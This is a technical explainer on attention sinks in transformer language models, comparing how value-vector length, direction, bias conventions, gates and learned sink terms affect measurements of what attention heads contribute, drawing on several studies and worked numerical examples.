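- With the score held fixed at a high value, the vector shrinks towards one whose entries are all equal. Such a vector raises the score of every possible next character by the same amount, so it doesn't alter the prediction. Starting from random values, its expected length is about 1/√V of the original for a vocabulary of V characters, or an eighth when V is 64.

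Because the sink's attention score is finite, the other tokens still get some weight and contribute slightly to the output. The theory also predicts that the sink's value vector has a small component that cancels this contribution, so it should point slightly against the other tokens' value vectors.

The proofs don't show that a sink must form. In the simplified model, a start token with a low score works just as well if its vector cancels the leak. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and report that in practice training ends with a high score. The actual model followed the predicted growth only roughly. Its score rose in line with log t between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then rose faster, and levelled off at about 100,000 steps.

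A control experiment better supports the idea that the softmax drives the process. When the researchers replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, the model learned the task within 200 steps. The start token's score did not rise, and its vector did not shrink.

#### The same pattern in full-sized models

Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that switches between dormant and active states. Head 25 of layer 16 gives most of its attention weight to the first token on Wikipedia text, but not on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code and had little effect on Wikipedia text. Whether a head is dormant therefore depends on the input, and a survey that used only prose would have missed this head's role in predicting code.

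To test whether the two effects occur in the training of a large model, they used OLMo-7B, whose developers published copies of the model from many stages of training. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the period rose quickly and then stayed between 90% and 100%. The value vectors of all the tokens shrank at first, but those of the two sinks kept shrinking until they were far smaller than the rest. Most of this further shrinking happened between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the first token's scores were rising.

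This matches the small model, but the evidence comes from one layer and one two-sentence prompt about summer and winter. The researchers describe the logarithmic growth as inconclusive for large models. A sink does not require a special start token, since OLMo has none and whatever word comes first still becomes a sink.

### What normalisation contributes

In a one-layer model, the head receives the same start token in the same form every time. A large model has hundreds of heads spread over dozens of layers, and the first token can be any word, so each head would seem to need its own way of recognising the first token and shortening its value vector.

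*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why models can give high weight to tokens with small value vectors more easily than one might expect. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's feed-forward network adds very large numbers, called "spikes", to a few entries of the first token's residual stream. The spikes remain until a network near the end of the model cancels them. They depend far more on the token's position than on its meaning. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced spikes when placed first. Periods and line breaks can also produce them.

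Every head then reads the residual stream through a normalisation step, which divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries. For example, if two tokens have the vectors (1000, 3, −2, 1) and (1000, −5, 4, 2), normalisation turns them into about (2, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002) and (2, −0.010, 0.008, 0.004). The spike accounts for almost all of each vector's length, so dividing by that length shrinks the entries that distinguish the tokens to nearly zero. The head therefore receives a sparse vector, with only a few entries far from zero, that is almost the same for every text.

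Sun and colleagues derive that a sink's key is a combination of a few rows of W_K, so it hardly varies between texts, and a head can learn queries that match it reliably. The same algebra applies to value vectors. A head can give every sink a short vector by learning a W_V in which one fixed combination of a few rows nearly cancels out, with little effect on tokens that have no spikes. This would explain how so many heads can learn to do it, but it is an inference from the algebra that the experiments on keys did not test.

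Sun and colleagues tested which parts of this are necessary by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens each, and changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are among a model's heads. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest spike | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
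| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Normalisation replaced by an entry-by-entry function | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| 8 numbers per head instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Training loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current vector | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
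| Gate for each head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |

Sinks persist almost unchanged when the spikes are mostly gone, so spikes are a convenient way to form a sink but not a requirement. Guo and colleagues also found that switching the training algorithm from Adam to plain gradient descent in three-layer models removed the spikes but left the sinks. GPT-2's sinks form differently. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), they depend heavily on the learned bias that the model adds to every query. Such a bias raises the score of any key that matches it, whatever the current word is, and setting it to zero drastically weakens the sinks.

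In the row for long positions, sinks almost disappeared when the model trained only on predictions with at least 2,048 tokens of context, even though the attention weights still had to sum to 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads that use nearby words ignore distant ones, and that training on short stretches of text encourages this. So the sum-to-1 rule creates a use for sinks, but whether a model develops them also depends on what it has to predict.

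### How short the vectors are

Mudarisov and colleagues measured the sink's value vector in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and divided its length by that of a typical vector in the same head. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in all five models. They describe this as 3 to 10 times shorter, but a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times shorter. They measured the lengths before applying the output matrix W_O, which could change the ratio. Guo and colleagues measured after W_O in Llama 3.1 8B and also found much shorter vectors for the first token.

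The drain can be milder in small models. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.42 in a model with 124 million parameters, where the first position received only 6.0% of the attention.

These ratios are small but not zero, which matters when the sink's weight is high. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.80 and all the other value vectors have length 1. With a ratio of 0.05, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.04, while the other tokens together can contribute up to 0.20. With a ratio of 0.30, the sink contributes 0.24, more than all the others can. Raising the sink's weight further doesn't help, because the head's output then approaches the sink's own vector, which has length 0.30. The ratio therefore sets a floor on how small this method can make the output. Since the figures are medians, half the heads in each model have a higher floor.

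The small contribution that sinks still make carries little information about the text. Su and colleagues describe earlier measurements in which this contribution was almost identical at every position and for different inputs, much like a fixed bias. This would be expected if normalisation makes the sink's input nearly constant. Fu and colleagues also report that setting the first token's value to zero reduces the models' performance only slightly.

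### Building the no-op into the model

If a head needs a way to add nothing, a designer can provide one directly. In 2023, the programmer Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, a change that *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) writes as

α_ij = exp(e_j) / (1 + Σ_m exp(e_m))

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator lets all the weights approach zero together when all the scores are very negative. The 1 acts like an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. Su and colleagues cite a result in which this change cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

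OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, replace the 1 with exp(b), where b is a number that each head learns. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how the models append b to the scores, apply the softmax, and discard b's share before averaging the value vectors. The models don't rescale the remaining weights, so those weights can sum to less than 1.

This gives an exact version of the implicit gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the new weights equal the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by σ(LSE − b), where LSE now covers every token. The ranking of the tokens within a head is therefore unchanged. Because the sink term has no value vector, a closed head adds nothing to the output. An ordinary sink is still more flexible, because its score depends on the query and can differ between positions, while b is the same at every position.

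Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, uses an explicit gate instead. As Fu and colleagues describe it, each head computes a number g_i between 0 and 1 from the vector at the current position and multiplies its output by it:

y_i = g_i Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where g_i = σ(x_i · w)

Here w is a learned vector. This gate depends only on what the residual stream already holds at position i, not on how well any key matches the query. Fu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 among the newer models with a sink term, and Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 among those with gates.

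The experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks act as gates on the output of attention heads. Adding an explicit gate for each head, computed from the current vector, cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4% without raising perplexity. Separate gates for each entry of a head's output cut it to 4.5%. A gate that was the same for every input barely reduced the ratio, and a single gate shared by all the heads left it at 31.2%. To substitute well for a sink, a gate therefore has to depend on the input and act separately on each head.

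#### What the attention maps then look like

All three designs can produce the same output from different attention weights. Here is the three-token example again. A's value vector is set to zero in the ordinary softmax, and A receives no attention in the other two designs.

| Design | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, A as sink | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | (0.30, 0.20) |
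| Learned sink term | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | (0.30, 0.20) |
| Explicit gate of 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | (0.30, 0.20) |

With a sink term, the row of the map is faint because its weights sum to only 0.20, which shows that the head is mostly closed. Software that rescales each row to sum to 1 would hide this. Value-weighted attention needs no correction here if it uses the weights before any rescaling. With an explicit gate, the map looks the same whether the gate is at 0.20 or 0.001, so B appears to get 75% of the attention even if the head adds almost nothing. Value-weighted attention then has to include the gate, as g_i α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖.

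Fu and colleagues compared attention maps on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Models with an ordinary softmax showed the usual bright stripe at the first token, but the gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next models did not. In two-dimensional plots of the ordinary models, queries clustered near the first token's key and far from the other keys. Queries and keys were both more spread out in the newer models, which the researchers say lets a head select tokens more precisely. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the plots can't show that removing the sinks caused the difference.

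Heads still go dormant in models that don't use the first token as a sink. Fu and colleagues averaged each head's gate value in Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, using 1 minus the sink's weight where there was no explicit gate. In all three models, some heads' gates were open most of the time and many others were almost always nearly shut. Dormancy appears as high weight on the first token in Llama, as attention weights that sum to well under 1 in gpt-oss, and as a low gate value in Qwen3-Next.

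The value-state drain can disappear. In the 124-million-parameter models of *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, every version with a learned sink term sent its spare attention to that term, and the first token's value vector kept an ordinary length. One gated version put 7.1% of its attention on the first position, slightly more than the ungated model, but the value vector there had an ordinary length and the gate suppressed it instead. In such a model, you can't tell from the attention weight or the length of the value vector that the head is doing nothing.

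### Giving diffusion models a fixed sink

In diffusion language models, no token is restricted to attending to itself, because every position can attend to every other. These models start from text made entirely of mask tokens and fill in the words over many steps.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that these models form sinks anyway, often on mask tokens, and that the sinks move from one step to the next as the masks disappear. They sampled 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 ordinary tokens in each of two models. Value vectors had an average length of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. The ratios, 0.31 and 0.40, are somewhat higher than the medians in the left-to-right models, which is consistent with sinks forming on whatever tokens are available at each step.

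The researchers then added one extra token that could attend only to itself, while all the others could attend to it, as with the first token in a left-to-right model. They converted a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters into a diffusion model, with and without the extra token. The extra token raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.5% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 35.2% to 48.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. It lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 37.8% on a test of social reasoning. The gains were smaller at 1.5 billion parameters, where accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from 65.5% to 68.2%.

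Placing the added token at the end of the text worked about as well as placing it at the beginning, and using two or four tokens helped little more than using one. In the middle layers, the added token received a large share of the attention and had a much shorter value vector than the other tokens, although the design did not require its value vector to be short.

In the same experiments, explicit gates helped on most tests at half a billion parameters, but at 1.5 billion they lowered the ARC-Easy score from 65.5% to 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding new gates to an already trained model can make it unstable. This would fit with the results of Sun and colleagues, whose gated models were trained from scratch and lost no performance.

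Zhang and colleagues also trained a version in which the extra token's value vector was fixed at zero in every layer. It scored 55.7% on ARC-Easy and 48.8% on HellaSwag, almost the same as the version with a learned value vector. Because a token with a zero value vector can't add anything to any output, nearly all of the improvement must come from the attention it takes away from the other tokens.

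## What length leaves out: direction, cancellation and the zero point

Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between two tokens whose transformed value vectors are (3, 0) and (−3, 0.2). Each weighted vector has a length of about 1.5, so value-weighted attention gives both tokens a high score. But the vectors almost cancel, and the head adds only (0, 0.1), which is about a fifteenth as long as either weighted vector.

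Direction also matters for short vectors. In the three-token example, A cancels 0.08 of the 0.30 that B adds, which A's 14% share of the summed length does not show.

A head could in principle add nothing even when no token has a short value vector, if the weighted value vectors cancel. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* tested whether training leads to this solution, using random input vectors and a task in which a fixed gate vector determined what the head should output. In all the runs, training instead produced a sink with a value vector near zero. So heads probably don't rely on cancellation to switch off, but it still affects what they add when active.

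Direction also matters in cache eviction. *MomentKV* (2026) examined Llama-3-8B with an eviction rule that keeps the tokens with the most accumulated attention. The average value vector of the discarded tokens was nearly at right angles to that of the kept tokens, so the kept tokens could not replace it. Discarding those tokens changed the output by more than 20% on average, and the paper attributes most of this error to the difference in direction, not to the amount of attention lost.

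### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone propose a score that takes direction into account. The contribution weight of token j is the projection of its weighted vector onto the head's output, as a fraction of that output:

c_ij = (y_i · α_ij f(x_j)) / ‖y_i‖²

The weighted vectors add up to y_i, so their dot products with y_i add up to ‖y_i‖², and the contribution weights add up to 1. A token that points against the output has a negative share. Writing the dot product in terms of lengths and an angle splits the score into three factors:

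c_ij = α_ij × (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖y_i‖) × cos(y_i, f(x_j))

The three quantities are the attention weight, the relative norm (the length of the transformed value vector divided by the length of the output) and the cosine between the transformed value vector and the output. In the three-token example, the output is (0.22, 0.20), with a length of about 0.30.

| Token | Attention weight | Relative norm | Cosine | Contribution weight | Share of summed length |
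|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.34 | −0.74 | −20% | 14% |
| B | 0.15 | 6.73 | 0.74 | 75% | 52% |
| C | 0.05 | 13.45 | 0.67 | 45% | 34% |

Cunningham and Cirone also define a version that projects each vector onto the combined output of all heads in a layer, so the shares add up to 1 across all heads and tokens together. Most of their measurements use this version.

A contribution weight near zero can mean that a token adds almost nothing, or that it adds a long vector which other tokens cancel. In the opening pair of tokens, the first has a contribution weight of 0 and the second has 100%, because only the second has any component along the output (0, 0.1). Yet setting the first token's vector to zero would move the output to (−1.5, 0.1). The tokens' components at right angles to the output always cancel, because the output has no component in those directions.

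Contribution weights also become extreme when the output is close to zero. If two tokens with equal attention weights have the vectors (1, 0) and (−0.98, 0), the output is (0.01, 0) and their contribution weights are 5,000% and −4,900%. Dividing by the whole layer's output makes this less likely, because the sum over all heads is close to zero less often than a single head's output is. In Cunningham and Cirone's tests, contribution weights still predicted the effect of removing tokens better than value-weighted attention did.

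### Which factor matters most in Llama-3.1-8B

To find out how much each factor matters, Cunningham and Cirone ran Llama-3.1-8B on 32 texts of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They sampled five million contribution weights, multiplied different combinations of the factors, and fitted a straight line to predict the contribution weights from each product. R² is the share of the variation in contribution weights that the line accounts for.

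| Factors multiplied together | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative norm | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight, relative norm | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight, cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm, cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

The contribution weight is the product of all three factors, so the R² for that product would be 1 by definition. The table can therefore show which factors most affect the contribution weight, but not whether the weight is a good measure of what the model uses.

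For tokens after the first, attention weight alone accounts for less than half of the variation. Multiplying the weight by the relative norm raises R² from 0.449 to 0.579, while multiplying it by the cosine instead raises R² to 0.834. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were similar, at 0.455, 0.587 and 0.863.

Length adds little here because ordinary tokens don't differ much in length. The ratio of a token's contribution weight to its attention weight equals its relative norm times the cosine. Cunningham and Cirone found a correlation of 0.949 between that ratio and the cosine alone. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that, within a head, the value vectors of tokens other than the sink have nearly constant lengths. The cosine varies much more and can change sign.

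Cunningham and Cirone conclude that direction matters more than magnitude, but the column for all tokens shows the opposite. Attention weight combined with relative norm reaches 0.489 there, against 0.305 for attention weight combined with cosine. A single line has to fit both the first token and all the others. Because the first token has a high weight but a very short vector, a product that leaves out length greatly overestimates its contribution. Length is thus mainly useful for telling sinks from ordinary tokens, and direction for telling ordinary tokens apart.

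For the first token alone, attention weight has an R² of only 0.079, while relative norm and cosine together reach 0.725. These figures don't establish Cunningham and Cirone's conclusion that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention score, because the relative norm is divided by the output's length. A higher weight on the first token usually shortens the output, so the relative norm may already reflect some of the effect of attention.

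They also averaged each score for the first token over all layers, heads and positions:

| Score | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

According to the paper, contribution weights reduce the first token's share even further than value-weighted attention does. The 1B model contradicts this, since its figure rises from 0.147 to 0.243. The columns for the 3B and 8B models are identical to three decimal places, which is very unlikely for two separately measured models, so one of them is probably a copying error. (The paper's text attributes the figures to the 8B model.)

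The 0.159 in the middle row also may not be a share that we can compare with 0.142, because value-weighted attention is a length and, as the paper defines it, doesn't add up to 1 across tokens. Attention weights and contribution weights both add up to 1. The first token's share falls from attention weights to contribution weights by a factor of 5 in the 8B model and 2.6 in the 1B model.

Contribution weights also look more concentrated than attention when the first token is excluded. In the 8B model, the average entropy (a measure of how evenly a head spreads its weights) was 2.61 for attention, 2.58 for value-weighted attention and 2.27 for contribution weights. These equal the entropies of an even spread over about 14, 13 and 10 tokens. Cunningham and Cirone suggest that direction filters out attended tokens that don't fit the output. However, multiplying weights by almost any factor that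 varies between tokens, even a random one, tends to make them less even, so the drop in entropy is weak evidence of filtering.

### The direction of the sink

The sink's short value vector tends to point away from those of other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found an average cosine of about −0.2 between the first token's transformed value vector and those of later tokens. The later tokens' vectors had an average cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Mudarisov and colleagues, measuring before W_O, found median cosines between −0.1 and −0.2 for the sink in all five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models they tested. Guo and colleagues predicted this pattern in 2024 from a simplified model, in which it cancels the leak from the other tokens, although Cunningham and Cirone say that existing theories don't explain it.

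The sink's opposing direction affects methods that select tokens by attention weight. Mudarisov and colleagues summed the weighted vectors of the highest-weight tokens in a head, then scored from 0 to 1 how well closeness to that sum separated the selected tokens from the rest. With 16 tokens selected in Llama 3.2 1B, the score was about 0.6 without the sink and 0.15 with it. They describe the sink as a learned subtraction along the direction that the head's ordinary tokens share, rather than a pure no-op.

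#### Why the output is shortest below full attention

If the sink only absorbed attention, the output should be shortest when the sink has all of it. To see what happens when its vector isn't zero, write s for the sink's transformed value vector, α for its weight and w for the average that the head would compute without it. The output is αs + (1 − α)w, and its squared length is

‖y‖² = α²‖s‖² + 2α(1 − α)(s · w) + (1 − α)²‖w‖²

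As α changes, the output moves along a straight line from w to s. The point on that line closest to zero is at

α* = (‖w‖² − s · w) / ‖w − s‖²

This is below 1 whenever s · w is smaller than ‖s‖². A right angle between the sink and the other vectors is enough, but if the sink opposes them, the minimum moves to a lower weight and the output is shorter there. In the three-token example, the output is shortest when A has a weight of 0.955. The output's length is then 0.053, compared with 0.10 when A has all the attention.

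A realistic example shows when the effect is large. Suppose the sink's value vector has length 0.2 and all the others have length 1. The others have a cosine of −0.2 with the sink's vector and 0.2 with each other. If the head spreads its remaining attention evenly over many tokens, the average of their value vectors has a length of about 0.45.

| Sink's attention weight | Length of output | Sink's contribution weight |
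|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

The output is shortest at a weight of 0.75. If the sink's vector were at right angles to the others, the minimum length would be 0.18, at a weight of 0.83.

The last column shows how a sink that opposes the other tokens can still have a positive contribution weight on average. Once the sink has more than half of the attention in this example, the output points more towards its vector than against it. When the output is at its shortest, the sink's contribution weight equals its attention weight for any s and w. A sink can therefore account for most of a head's output when there is least of it, so a large share doesn't imply a large effect.

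Cunningham and Cirone plotted output length against sink weight for one head of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the output was shortest at a sink weight well below 1. Their formula has the same form as the one above, but treats ‖w‖ and s · w as constants for each head. Straight-line fits of the corresponding terms had median R² values above 0.8 and 0.7 in most layers, but both terms contain the factor 1 − α, which guarantees some of that fit. The paper's main text describes the first constant as the average length of the other tokens' vectors, when it should be the length of their average. In the example above, that mistake would replace 0.45 with 1 and move the minimum from 0.75 to 0.93.

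Averaging many value vectors preserves the direction they share and cancels much of the rest. The sink's value vector points against that shared direction, so it has the most effect when attention is spread over many tokens. In the example, its cosine with the average is −0.45, compared with −0.2 for any single token's value vector. This supports Cunningham and Cirone's hypothesis that sinks counteract the drift from many small attention weights while leaving a strongly attended token almost unchanged.

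They also looked at the direction of short outputs in one head. These outputs mostly lay outside a cone containing 90% of the ordinary tokens' value vectors, and they moved into the cone when the sink's vector was set to zero. This shift is expected, because without the sink's vector the output is a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors and has to point roughly where they do. The result confirms that the sink's vector makes up a large part of short outputs, but it doesn't show that the part it cancels was noise.

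In their survey, Su and colleagues cite small sink values as confirmation that sinks produce minimal updates. This is compatible with the geometry, because a vector can be small in absolute terms and still be large compared with the rest of a nearly closed head's output. Interventions are needed to test whether the model depends on that small vector.

### Moving the zero point

Lengths and cosines both assume a fixed zero. In many models, that zero is partly arbitrary, because a head's attention weights sum to 1. Add the same vector c to every transformed value vector:

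Σ_j α_ij (f(x_j) + c) = y_i + c

Adding the same vector c to every value vector in a head changes the output by exactly c at every position in every text. Many models add a fixed output bias after summing the heads, so subtracting c from that bias gives a model that computes the same function as the original with different value vectors.

*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves the underlying identity for the value bias b_V, which passes through the weighted average unchanged. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives the same result after the output matrix. The consequence for norm-based analysis follows directly, as the three-token example with c = (−2, 0) shows.

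| Token | Attention weight | Shifted vector | Weighted length | Share of summed length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | (−2.1, 0) | 1.68 | 88% | 93% |
| B | 0.15 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0.05 | (−2, 4) | 0.22 | 12% | 7% |

B had the largest share of the summed length and now has none, while A's share has risen from 14% to 88%. The contribution weights have changed just as much, so accounting for direction doesn't solve the problem. The model's predictions are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which table is right either.

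Interventions that set a vector to zero also depend on where the zero point is. Zeroing A's vector moves the output by 0.08 in the original model and by 1.68 in the shifted one. Deleting A and redistributing its attention has the same effect on the output in both models.

The two biases have to change together for the model to stay the same. Namazifar and colleagues replaced the value biases of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with random numbers between −5 and 5 and left the output biases unchanged. Accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 96.4% to 49.1%, about what guessing would give.

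#### Which models have this freedom

BERT, RoBERTa and BART have value biases. Among the 18 more recent models that Gröger and colleagues examined, only the five Qwen2.5 models do. The other 13 include versions of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, SmolLM2 and Qwen3.

Software can change the zero point without the user noticing. By default, TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, moves every value bias into the layer's output bias. According to the documentation for its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, this is because the bias has a constant effect and it doesn't matter which head it belongs to. The library also moves the learned biases of the normalisation step into the value biases, and from there into the output bias. Kobayashi and colleagues instead include b_V in f(x). The same model can therefore have different norms under the two conventions, so a comparison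 between papers needs to use one of them throughout.

The BERT results still hold even though the zero point is arbitrary. The heads that attend most to [SEP] tend to give it a short vector even with the bias included, although BERT could have used any constant vector and subtracted it afterwards. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the arbitrary zero means that a head in a model with biases could perform a no-op through a sink with a long vector, and a search for short vectors would miss it.

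In a model with no value or output bias, zero has a clear meaning because a head that adds the zero vector leaves the residual stream unchanged. The weights can't absorb a constant shift in the value vectors, so the shortness of the sink tokens' value vectors in Llama and Mistral models doesn't depend on a convention about biases.

Learned sink terms and explicit gates also determine the zero point. If the weights on the tokens sum to 0.20 at one position and 0.90 at another, adding c to every value vector changes the output by 0.20c at the first and 0.90c at the second, and no single output bias can cancel both changes.

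### Measuring distance from the mean

One way to avoid the problem is to measure each vector from the mean m of the head's transformed value vectors:

α_ij ‖f(x_j) − m‖

Adding c to every vector also adds c to m, so the difference between each vector and m stays the same. This score equals the distance the output would move if one replaced token j's vector with m and held the weights fixed. Value-weighted attention gives the corresponding distance when the replacement is a zero vector.

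The result depends on the choice of mean. In the three-token example, the plain average of the three vectors gives A, B and C scores of 1.22, 0.29 and 0.14. The attention-weighted average, which is the head's output, gives 0.30, 0.27 and 0.19. The shift by (−2, 0) changes none of these numbers.

A comes first under both means, even though it has the shortest vector in the original model. A sink's vector is usually far from the average vector because it is so short, so a score based on distance from the mean can rank a sink highly. This is consistent with the norm-based finding. A sink adds little compared with a zero vector, but replacing its vector with an average one would change the output a great deal, because the sink has so much of the attention. Comparing with zero is appropriate for measuring what the head adds, while comparing with the mean is appropriate for measuring what attending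 to this particular token changes.

Researchers working on cache eviction developed similar scores that measure how much the output changes when a token is removed. The deletion formula in *DropKV* uses only the difference between the head's average and the token's value, so adding the same vector to every value vector has no effect on it. *CAOTE* (2025) also ranks tokens by the change in attention output after removal, and gives an example in which including the value vectors changes which token is discarded. *ValueDiff* (2026) bounds the error using the spread of the cached value vectors, which also depends only on the differences between them.

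*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) extends the argument to errors in the attention weights. If a token's transformed value vector is close to the head's output, moving some attention onto or off that token hardly changes the output, however long the vector is. Compressing the token's key, which introduces errors in its attention weight, is then relatively safe.

Subtracting a mean can help with keys as well. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) subtracts the average image key from the keys of image tokens to remove an offset they all share, then compares them with the key of a text sink. Skipping the subtraction had little effect on sink detection in most of the seven models, but made it less accurate in Gemma-4-E2B.

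### Size and information

A vector can be long because the head adds the same thing for every token. Suppose a head's transformed value vector is (10, 0.1) for every plural noun and (10, −0.1) for every singular one. The length is almost exactly 10 in both cases, and only the second number distinguishes plural from singular. If that number were 0 for both, the vector would be almost exactly as long but would carry no information about which kind of noun the head had attended to.

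Gröger and colleagues use a decomposition that separates the two parts. Averaged over inputs x, the squared length of any varying vector a(x) with mean ā is

E‖a(x)‖² = ‖ā‖² + E‖a(x) − ā‖²

The first term comes from what all the inputs share, and the second from what differs between them. For the nouns, with singular and plural equally common, the two terms are 100 and 0.01. The mean here has to come from many texts, whereas the previous calculation used the mean over the tokens of one text.

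Gröger and colleagues applied the decomposition to LoRA, a method that adapts a model to a task by adding a small trained update to its weight matrices. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the shared part made up 89% of the squared length of the vectors the updates added at the last input token. Replacing each update with only its shared part preserved 85% of the improvement on those tasks. These vectors come from LoRA updates, not from attended tokens, but the result shows that a vector can have a large effect on what the model does without carrying any information about the input.

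*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sinks with large value vectors as computationally active, because a head adds those vectors at many positions. Such a sink can have a large effect on the residual stream. But if its vector is the same in every text, only the amount the head adds varies, and that depends on the sink's attention weight. The amount can give later layers information about the attending position, such as whether the head found a match there, but not about the sink token.

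Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero only in heads that gave that token more than 75% of their attention. This had little effect, so they concluded that the vector carries no useful semantic information in those heads. A vector without semantic information could still act as a fixed bias that the model needs.

Direction can matter even when length stays the same. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that take several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. The researchers turned head outputs towards the sink's value vector and then rescaled each output to its original length, which consistently improved performance.

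## From one head to a whole layer

Because every head in a layer adds its own vector to a position, a token's contribution to the layer is the sum of its weighted vectors from all the heads:

Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j), where h numbers the heads

We have to add these vectors before taking the length, because vectors from different heads can partly cancel. Suppose the head in the three-token example is updating token C, which attends to A, B and itself. This head adds (0.30, 0) from B. A second head gives nearly all its attention to B and adds (−0.10, 0.20). The two lengths sum to 0.52, but the layer adds (0.20, 0.20) from B, which has length 0.28.

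The layer also keeps the vector that was already in C's residual stream. If that vector is (0.6, 0.6), adding the (0, 0.20) that the first head takes from C makes C's own part (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. B had the largest share of the summed length in the first head, at 52%, but in the whole layer it has 21% and C has 73%.

### Splitting a normalised sum

BERT then normalises the total, which seems to mix the tokens' parts together for good. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed how to keep them apart. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean m(y) of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation s(y), multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ, and adds a learned bias β:

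LN(y) = ((y − m(y)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction works on each part separately. The standard deviation does not split this way, but it is just one number per position, and we know it once the model has run. With that number fixed, normalisation distributes over the sum:

LN(Σ_j y_j) = Σ_j g(y_j) + β, where g(y_j) = ((y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ

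The output of the whole attention block at position i is then

Σ_{j≠i} g(Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)) + g(Σ_h α_ii^h f^h(x_i) + x_i) + β

The first term is what the position takes from other tokens (its context), and the second is what it keeps of itself.

These parts add up exactly to the model's real output, but they don't show what would happen if one were missing, because s(y) depends on all of them. For example, suppose the own part is (3, −1, −2, 0) and the context part is (1, −1, 0, 0). The standard deviation of their sum is 2.45, so the formula divides both parts by 2.45. Without the context part, the standard deviation would be 1.87 and the own part would be 31% longer. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) treats a similar split as approximate for this reason.

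### The context-mixing ratio

To measure how much a position takes from other tokens, Kobayashi and colleagues compare the lengths of the two parts:

r_i = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖)

They call this the context-mixing ratio. It is 0% if the position takes nothing from other tokens and 50% if the two parts are equally long. In the example, before normalisation, A and B together add the vector (0.12, 0.20), which has length 0.23, so the ratio is 0.23/1.23, or 19%. Judging by attention weights alone, about 97% of what C receives would come from other tokens.

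The researchers computed the ratio for every position and layer on 992 Wikipedia sequences, with about 12% of the tokens replaced by [MASK], which marks a word for BERT to fill in. They compared the ratio with four less complete measures.

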